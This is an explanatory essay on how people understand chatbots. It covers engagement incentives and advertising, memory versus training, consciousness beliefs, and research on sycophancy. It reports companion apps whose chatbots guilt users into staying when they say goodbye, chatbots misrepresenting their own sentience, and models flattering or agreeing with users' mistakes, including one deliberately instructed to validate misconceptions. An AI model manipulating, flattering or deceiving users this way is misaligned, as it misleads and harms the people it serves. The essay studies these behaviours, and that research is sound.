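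Chat logs provide some evidence about which kinds of messages go with long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Both comparisons account for how far into the conversation the message came. They cannot show whether such messages keep people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to flirt with the chatbot or ask whether it is conscious.

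People may keep talking to a chatbot because it annoys them, as an experiment with companion apps found. So a company that trained only on thumbs-up ratings would not necessarily get the chatbot that people talk to longest.

### Does the company earn more when people talk more?

Whether a company profits from longer conversations depends on how the user pays. With a flat subscription, each extra message costs the company money to process and brings in no direct revenue. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs one cent. After 500 replies the company has $15 left, and after 2,000 it has nothing. The company makes the most money if she uses the chatbot just enough to renew. OpenAI makes a related point about renewals when it says that people will stay subscribed for the long term if ChatGPT genuinely helps them.

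Advertising changes a company's incentives. OpenAI announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would begin showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the Free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can opt out, but they then get fewer messages a day.

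According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, ads can be bought by the view or by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports on a leaked sales document that offered ads for as little as $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the launch price. At that rate, one view brings in 1.5 cents. If a reply again costs one cent and carries one ad, OpenAI earns half a cent on each reply. Under these assumptions, longer conversations with free users increase its profit, while those with subscribers reduce it.

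Altman once said that "ads-plus-AI is sort of uniquely unsettling to me". OpenAI now promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will put users' trust ahead of revenue. During its test of ads, it has also kept them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Long, intimate conversations about a user's distress, which worry critics most, should therefore bring in little advertising money directly.

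Advertising gives people a better reason to suspect OpenAI's motives than they had in 2025, but a motive is not evidence of what happened in training. Advertising also cannot explain HH, which OpenAI released more than nine months before its first ad. The company already had other reasons to want more users, including competition with Google and having to justify its valuation to investors.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

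Companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support, so for many of them a long conversation is the product. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye. Manipulative replies included "You're leaving already?" and "I exist solely for you".

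| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes | Showed ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. De Freitas and colleagues take its rate of zero as support for the view that a company's aims shape its chatbot, but one such app is thin evidence. There are other possible explanations. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters created by its users, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling without being trained to. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method for lengthening conversations two years earlier. Clinging at the end of a chat is therefore not a good test of whether a company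 optimises for engagement.

The tactics do keep people in the conversation. In a separate experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got any of the manipulative replies stayed longer and wrote more messages and words than those who got the plain farewell. After "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", people stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after the plain farewell.

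Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the manipulative replies. Participants did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving (one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"), but a company that only counted messages would have recorded this as engagement.

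A final experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps already lose users quickly. The tactics may therefore extend a conversation briefly but drive the user away from the app. If so, users are right that the chatbot is trying to keep them from leaving, but wrong to assume that this is good for business.

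## Why do chatbots agree with people, and are they mirrors?

Many chatbots agree with people more than they should. Users explain this in several ways in the r/ChatGPT posts collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*.

Many people complain about flattery without knowing the word "sycophancy", so the researchers took terms from 21 academic papers and kept the 73 closest to it in meaning. They searched the forum for these terms and kept what users wrote between July and December 2025. They then coded the resulting 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, by 54,014 users, and grouped them into themes.

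Some users blamed the human raters in RLHF, who favour answers that confirm their own views. Others blamed the training text, reasoning that people like to please one another and that a model trained on their writing will do the same. Many thought companies made chatbots agreeable to keep customers engaged. One user thought that the chatbot reflects whatever its user puts in. Another believed that everyone's conversations shape the chatbot, and that their own liking for affirmation was partly to blame for its flattering other people.

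We can't tell from the study how common each explanation is. Its percentages come from counting words on lists, and the researchers call them estimates. For example, about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned RLHF as the cause, which would be some 70 posts and comments in the whole collection. But the search terms included "conversation", "press" and "letter", so much of that collection may have nothing to do with flattery. The study gives no percentage for the business explanation.

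One user did offer evidence of a deliberate decision, quoting an instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, showed that the instruction was real by comparing the prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix in April 2025, using text that someone else had extracted from the chatbot. The instruction is better evidence for mirroring than for a motive, since it doesn't show why OpenAI wanted the chatbot to match its users. OpenAI had also removed it months before most of these posts appeared.

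### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Early research supported the users who blamed human raters. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then examined the human preference data used in training. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This was only a tendency, which leaves open why it would produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time.

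Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this mathematically. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Each answer has a reward *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

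When two answers have equal rewards, raters are expected to prefer each one 50% of the time. If a user has made a mistake, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The next step trains the model towards answers with high rewards, while a penalty stops it from moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

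original probability × exp(*r*/β)

where β sets how closely the penalty holds the model to its starting point. With a large β the model barely changes, and with a small β the rewards dominate. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

If the model originally agreed with the mistaken user 20% of the time, the odds of agreement were 1 to 4. Tuning multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β).

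| β | Odds multiplied by | Tuned model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% of the time |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% of the time |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% of the time |

So raters who are almost indifferent can produce a model that hardly ever corrects anyone. By the same arithmetic, if raters prefer the correction 55% of the time, a model with β = 0.1 will agree with the mistake only 3% of the time.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that originally agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 0.1. Training of this kind should therefore do little damage where the model already gave the same answer almost every time, and more where its answers were split.

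The example assumes that rewards don't vary among agreeing answers or among corrections. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, that the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the ideal result. It uses a single reward signal, whereas companies combine several, including some for accuracy. Real rewards vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if the average correction scores better.

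To find out how often rewards favour agreement in practice, they took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, much as Chai did to lengthen conversations. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

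It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and the newsletter Interconnects also described it as probable when discussing the GPT-4o episode. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. This gives some support to the user who thought that everyone's conversations shape the chatbot, although the ratings take effect only when the company trains on them.

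### Do current models still agree too readily?

The most up-to-date comparison, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), tested 106 models, including some released that autumn. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

When the user said "I've settled on Willow" before asking whether it was the better choice, the models answered yes more often than when the question was neutral. The increase averaged 24 percentage points, and 105 of the 106 models showed one. By this measure, nearly all current chatbots lean towards what the user wants to hear.

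They don't do so for every wording, though. Older models tended to say yes more often to "Willow is the better choice, right?" than to the neutral question "Is Willow the better choice?", but in five of six model families the newest releases said yes less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna was 28 points less likely to agree after "right?" and 48 points more likely after "I've settled on it". Developers may have trained their models to resist one common way of seeking agreement, but Parikh could not establish the cause. One-word answers also leave out the advice and caveats that a chatbot would normally add.

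Four open projects publish copies of their models from different stages of training, so Parikh could see when the tendency grew. In all four, post-training increased agreement with a stated preference. The clearest jump came in OLMo 3.1 32B, when its developers trained it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before this step and by 42 points after it. This supports the users who blamed raters' preferences. But the 19-point effect was already considerable, so earlier training must have contributed too, and those who blamed the training text may be partly right.

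Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked each question alone, with a correct suggestion from the user, and with a wrong one. Every model did best with a correct suggestion and worst with a wrong one. Following the user's suggestion therefore sometimes helps, so a test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem.

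Larger models in this study were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Earlier research summarised by Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with size. The two findings come from different models and tests, but the older one can no longer be relied on to predict how a bigger model will behave. None of the 14 models was a closed commercial model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so the results may not apply to them.

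### What chatbots do mirror

The user who called ChatGPT a mirror described something researchers have measured, including in style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models write one speaker's lines in conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and practice dialogues for English learners. They compared each model's line with the line before it and with the human line it replaced.

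The models usually adapted to the other speaker, often more than the original lines did. In 38 of 48 comparisons, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words. Post-trained models repeated more names, but models with only pretraining generally adapted more. This makes sense because pretraining rewards a model for continuing a passage in the same style, as text usually does. Mirroring someone's tone and agreeing with their opinions therefore seem to have different origins, since post-training often reduces mirroring and can increase agreement.

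Chatbots also respond to opinions that the user states. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. In Seo and colleagues' study, the most damaging wording of a wrong suggestion was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. But a model that replies "X" may be answering the literal question, which asks what "we" think.

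Seo and colleagues found that "I am very sure" swayed the models more than "I am not very sure", but claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. Parikh's results seem to point the other way, since 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" than with the version ending in "right?" However, Seo's questions had correct answers, while Parikh's did not. "Maybe" also makes the statement easier to agree with, because either name might be the better choice. Users can't assume that sounding less certain will always get them a more independent answer.

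Models can even infer views that the user hasn't stated. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had two models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's past conversations in the context window. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their politics.

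Past conversations by themselves made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could work them out. When the student judged the model's guess very accurate, the rating rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The mirror theory therefore passes the prediction test for political views, provided that the conversation gives the model enough information to work out what those views are.

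### Where the mirror theory fails

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare AI sycophancy to a "private mirror". They note that a human flatterer, such as a courtier, may steer the conversation towards a subject that invites praise, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to an opinion or feeling the user has already revealed. That fits many of the experiments, but not the replies that irritated some Reddit users, in which ChatGPT began by praising an ordinary technical question even though the user had offered no opinion to reflect.

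A second part of Jain and colleagues' study shows how much the results depend on the model. They adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the forum had decided they had. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

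The models first answered without any past conversations. The researchers then gave them either a student's conversations or a memory profile, a summary of what those conversations revealed about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
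| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Given the same stories, GPT 4.1 Mini took the user's side more than twice as often as Gemini. If chatbots were simply mirrors, all five should have replied in much the same way. The difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to their successors, but the comparison is still evidence against the mirror theory.

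Context also affects chatbots differently than it would if they mirrored the user. Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones that contained no personal details, and sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. How well a model had understood a student's personality made no significant difference. The large increases with memory profiles may be due more to the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply.

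A user who suspects that memory is making a chatbot more flattering could therefore be right about one product and wrong about another. The researchers built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also concludes that they may increase sycophancy. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, was more cautious, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

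Refusals are another problem for the mirror theory. A chatbot trained to refuse requests for weapon-making instructions will usually do so, even though the user has made their wishes clear. However, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* suggests that safeguards may weaken during long conversations. In the logs of its 19 participants, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The participants were selected because they had reported psychological harm, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy is in ordinary use.

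The mirror theory works best for tone and for opinions that the user has revealed. It is less reliable for predicting whether a chatbot will praise a question, condemn someone's behaviour or refuse a request. It can also lead people to blame themselves for something the developer did.

### Novices who blamed their own prompts

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two pieces of code for training models. Each piece contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the code with a chatbot's help. Each student used one chatbot for the first task and another for the second, and the order varied between students.

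Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, which had the solutions and was hidden from the student, identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs anyway, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct misconceptions. In the researchers' checks, the two were similarly accurate on questions that contained no misconception.

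With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49.3% of the performance gap between the faulty model and a repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 4.8%, which was not significantly different from no improvement, and they spent more of their time following bad advice. One student asked about a problem that the code didn't have. The chatbot confirmed the problem and supplied irrelevant new code, and the student used several more messages trying to get it to run.

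Yet 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic. Twelve saw no difference between the two, and five noticed only things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. On average, students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they did sense that the corrective one had helped them make more progress and given them more alternative ideas.

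Several students attributed the difference to their own prompts. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. But the students' messages contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots. The difference between the chatbots was an instruction that the researchers had written and the students couldn't see.

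The students were partly right about their prompts. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots had behaved much alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because such questions revealed little of what the person believed. The researchers had encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses to bring out the difference between the chatbots. Open questions might therefore have got the students better help, but their prompts didn't explain why one chatbot corrected them and the other did not.

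The experiment used an unusually sycophantic chatbot and short sessions, so it doesn't show how often people overlook flattery in everyday use. Half of the students described real chatbots that had changed their answers to agree with them. One explained that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't spot them in this task.

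## What do chatbots remember and learn from their users?

Some people believe that a chatbot learns from everything they type and keeps a growing record of their conversations. Others believe that it forgets them as soon as the conversation ends, that it writes each reply in isolation, and that any apparent continuity comes from the interface. Lin treats these beliefs as two forms of the same misconception.

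Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, gave an early description of the first belief. He had come across people who avoided ChatGPT because they didn't want to contribute to its training data, and others who had spent weeks pasting information into it to "train" a better bot. He told the second group that they were wasting their time, because conversations don't change the model's weights and every new chat starts from scratch. ChatGPT already had a simple memory feature by then, and that feature has since expanded so much that his advice about new chats is out of date.

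### What users think happens to their information

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding stored text and adding it to the model's input.) They found four mental models but did not count how many participants held each.

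Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one conversation, existing "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". Others thought it might extend the training data, including a participant from design studies who wondered whether the company relabels old chats and puts them into the model. A third group thought that the chatbot actively processes what it receives. One described earlier text accumulating in front of each new question, and another thought that the chatbot picks out important points and stores them in a separate "memory". A fourth group said they didn't know how memory works. Even a participant involved in AI research had never used the feature.

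The first three models are each partly right. A new chat starts without the text of the old one, companies train later models on users' chats, and ChatGPT stores selected details separately. Participants went wrong when they assumed that one of these explained the whole system. One participant believed that memory stays within a single chat window but complained that old questions about combustion had appeared in answers about unrelated coursework. If that happened in a new chat, it contradicted their theory.

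Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, studied chatbots connected to other services. They gave 21 American adults invented personal details and asked them to start booking a New York hotel through Google's chatbot, Gemini, and through ChatGPT. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used Expedia's. The participants then drew diagrams of where they thought the information had gone. The researchers sorted these diagrams into four mental models.

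| Mental model | What participants thought happened | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | The chatbot collects the details, exchanges data with its parent company and completes the booking | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot passes the details to its parent company, which deals with the booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and its parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
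| Agent | The chatbot sends the details straight to the booking service | 9 | 21 |

All but one of the participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Expedia's logo may explain part of the difference, since it showed people that a familiar company was handling their booking, whereas most did not notice the Google Hotels logo. Google's reputation probably mattered too. Of two people who regarded Gemini and Google as the same thing, one was fairly relaxed about sharing payment details because she knew Google, and the other refused because of Google's record on privacy.

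The Agent model leaves out the parent company, so none of the participants included OpenAI in their account of ChatGPT. Some may have thought of ChatGPT and OpenAI as one thing. But anyone who really believed that ChatGPT only passed their details to Expedia overlooked the company that stores the conversation and may train on it. Most of the interviews took place when Gemini was still called Bard, so we can't infer from them how people picture the much more connected chatbots of 2026.

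### Where a diagnosis could be the next day

Lin suggests asking where a product stores information, how long it keeps the information, how it reuses it and under what policy, rather than whether a chatbot remembers us. If a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she has coeliac disease, her diagnosis could be in several places on Tuesday.

If she reopens Monday's chat, the product puts the saved conversation back into the context window, and the model can use the diagnosis immediately. If the conversation outgrows the window, the model may lose what she said at the beginning. Willison estimates that a token is about three quarters of a word, so a window of 100,000 tokens holds roughly 75,000 words. People at the company may be able to read the saved chat.

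In a new chat, the model can use the diagnosis only if the product supplies it from elsewhere. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve a reply. ChatGPT might therefore add the diagnosis to the context window when the user asks for a dinner recipe, but probably not when they ask about tax.

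A memory saved in ChatGPT lasts until the user deletes it, even if they have already deleted the chat it came from. Details that ChatGPT takes from past chats can change as the product updates them. The user, or anyone else who gets into their account, can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary doesn't include everything.

Claude would need the user's permission to store the diagnosis. Its memory is on by default for individual users, but it excludes health topics unless they allow them, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explained in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user might choose to include. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats, so it could find the diagnosis there even if it had not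 stored it in memory.

The company's logs are separate from what the chatbot remembers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* stated that the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. There are exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats that it has already separated from the user's account. In one legal exception that affected a very large number of people, a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times made OpenAI keep even deleted consumer chats until 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was still holding some chats from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

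People can also read logs under ordinary conditions. OpenAI said in late October 2026 that authorised staff and contractors may look at users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix problems, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve models. Google (2026), in a notice updated on 26 October, warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Notebookcheck quotes Google as saying that it keeps chats seen by reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

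In April 2026, the American Psychological Association's policy warned authors that the organisation running an AI tool would probably have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this treats different kinds of storage as the same, though they have different rules. His criticism is a little harsh, because the warning is correct about logs, and someone deciding whether to paste in a patient's record needs to know that first.

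ChatGPT can also send a diagnosis to a connected service or get it from one. It may use remembered details such as dietary preferences to write a better web search, so on Tuesday a search for restaurants might include "gluten-free". Whoever receives that search can read it and keep it under their own rules, which the chatbot's settings don't control. If she has connected her email and the clinic has written to her, ChatGPT might use the diagnosis even though she never mentioned it in a chat. Disconnecting her email stops future access but doesn't delete conversations that already used its contents.

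### When a chat becomes training data

The diagnosis can't have entered the model's weights by Tuesday, because the company would first have to select the chat for training, train a later model on it and release that model. The company's documents show whether this could happen but don't record whether it did.

The products differ in both what they remember and their default settings. OpenAI describes its training defaults in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic describes its own in *Is my data used for model training?*. For Gemini, Google (2025) gives the default, and a Google notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the rule.

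| Product | Memory across chats | Use of personal accounts' chats for training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Uses past chats, files and connected apps if memory is on (October 2026) | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro (November 2026) |
| Claude | On by default, without health and other sensitive topics (November 2026) | If the user allows it, with exceptions for safety reviews and feedback (June 2026) |
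| Gemini | Past chats available to free users outside Europe, according to 9to5Google (2026) (February 2026) | Allowed while the activity setting is on (undated), which was the default for adults in March 2025 |

Memory and training are separate settings in ChatGPT, so she could turn memory off and still let OpenAI use her chats to train a later model, or keep memory on and opt out of training. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026) that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but those steps might not remove her diagnosis.

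According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in July 2026, the company may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user has allowed training. If the user later withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using the chats for future models but can't remove them from models it has already trained. A model trained on the chats could reproduce parts of them for a stranger, although nobody can read them directly in its weights.

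### Why one chat rarely matters, and when it might

A single chat is a tiny part of a model's training data. If the company includes Monday's 2,000-token conversation in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it makes up one five-billionth of the total. Post-training uses far less text, so a chat selected for that stage could count for more, but it would still be one example among many.

The chat also adds little new information to the training data. If those data contain a million passages that begin "I was diagnosed with", and 10,000 of them continue with "coeliac disease", her chat raises that share from 1% to 1.0001%. That change is too small to make coeliac disease noticeably more common in the next model's answers.

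A rare string is different because the training data contains few alternative continuations of it. If her chat includes her full name and diagnosis, and no other text in the training data connects that name with an illness, a model that reproduced the data's frequencies perfectly would complete the sentence correctly every time. Real models don't learn that precisely, and a single mention usually leaves no recoverable trace. Recovery is more likely if the same details appear repeatedly, for example in an email signature that she pastes into hundreds of chats.

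Anthropic tells users in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models "do not store text like a database". A stranger is therefore unlikely to be able to look up a user's diagnosis, but a model may still have memorised it.

### How "it learned from me" can be false of the model and true of the product

Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, explaining that every copy of a Claude model loads the same unchanging file of weights. Two people using the same model therefore use identical weights. If one of them has coeliac disease, she may get a gluten-free recipe while the other gets a recipe for ordinary bread, because the product has put different text into their context windows.

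For her, the result is much the same as if the model had learned. The same is true within a single chat, when she corrects the chatbot once and it follows the correction for the rest of the conversation. Companies also blur the distinction between memory and training. OpenAI uses "learn" for what memory does with a user's preferences, and it also writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", so a reader could easily conclude that the two are the same process.

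Product memory has become much more like the diary that people imagined. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how it developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save notes, usually after a clear cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, it also began to draw on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version relies on that process to combine information from many conversations and keep it up to date. For example, after July it can update a note that the user is going to Singapore to say that the user went.

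The people who pasted information into ChatGPT for weeks would be less foolish to do so today, because some of it might carry over to their later chats. It would not improve the chatbot for anyone else unless OpenAI trained on it.

ChatGPT's memory has also become harder to inspect. In 2024, Willison told readers to review its short, explicit list of remembered fragments. OpenAI now provides a summary that may omit details, and lists sources under some replies, though these lists may not include everything that shaped the reply. The source lists partly address a complaint from one of Zhang and colleagues' participants that ChatGPT announced when it had updated its memory but not which memory it was using.

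### How accurate are the two beliefs?

The belief that a chatbot learns from every chat is partly right about the mechanism, because products store details for later conversations and companies train later models on chats. But both processes are selective, so "every" is wrong. The belief also usually implies, wrongly, that the model changes as people talk to it. The belief that a chatbot forgets everything is correct about the model but wrong about a product with memory switched on.

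The accuracy of lay theories about chatbot memory and learning depends heavily on settings. "It forgets everything" was a reasonable description of ChatGPT before April 2024, and it still describes what a user sees when memory is off. It is less accurate for ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't create new memories but can use existing ones unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. "It learns from every chat" is most accurate for a personal account with memory and training both on. It is less accurate for business accounts, whose chats OpenAI does not use for training by default.

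Each belief also leads people to some correct predictions. Someone who thinks the chatbot learns will correctly expect it to remember in a later chat that she can't eat gluten, if memory is on and has stored the fact. But if she corrects a mistake about a local restaurant's menu, she may wrongly expect the chatbot to give her neighbour the corrected answer the next day. Someone who thinks the chatbot forgets will correctly expect a new chat to drop most of a long, muddled conversation. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants started new chats for this reason when ChatGPT was stuck on a faulty instruction. With memory on, however, the product may put that instruction back into the new chat.

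## Do people see a mind behind the answers, or the company's hand?

People who feel that a chatbot remembers them may also feel that it understands them or wants something from them. Others see it as a program that does whatever its maker decided.

### How many people think a chatbot is conscious?

The best-known figure comes from a survey that Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published in 2024. They gave 300 Americans a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% chose a number above 1. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said that for most of the general public, AI consciousness "is already a reality".

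The 67% includes anyone who chose 2, so that goes too far. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. They found that 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was only 6. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, and typically thought it was fairly clever but felt little or nothing. States to do with intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while feelings such as happiness and fear averaged 12.

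In the second study, the share who ruled out consciousness completely was ten percentage points higher than in the first survey. Participants in the second study also took a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, since those who took the quiz first gave slightly higher consciousness ratings.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 17% of a representative sample of 1,099 Americans said in late 2024 that sentient robots or AIs already exist, while 45% said they don't and 38% were unsure. In a parallel sample from Prolific, the recruitment website that Colombatto and colleagues used for their second study, only 11% said that sentient robots or AIs already exist.

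The 2024 survey found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using a chatbot may persuade people that it has a mind, or people who already think so may enjoy using it more. Pauketat and colleagues' samples show the opposite pattern. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample, yet a smaller share believed in sentient AI. But the two groups also differed in education, politics and religion.

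The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys people in about 70 countries. When it asked whether they had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, 36.3% said yes. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises this as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious, but someone who had only felt understood by a chatbot could also have answered yes.

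CIP also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. Agnew, its research director, reports that 58% would find spontaneous questions convincing and 54% learning and adaptation, but only 37% statements of empathy. People may misjudge what sways them. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites an earlier study of chatbot dialogues in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking did more to make a chatbot seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found, using videos, that the way chatbots are presented also matters.

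When CIP asked people what an AI had done to give them this impression, one popular answer was "It started slowly changing its tone". Mirroring the user can produce such a change, and a memory feature can make a chatbot seem to learn about its user. These explanations don't rule out consciousness, but they make such signs weak evidence for it.

### Why the question is still open

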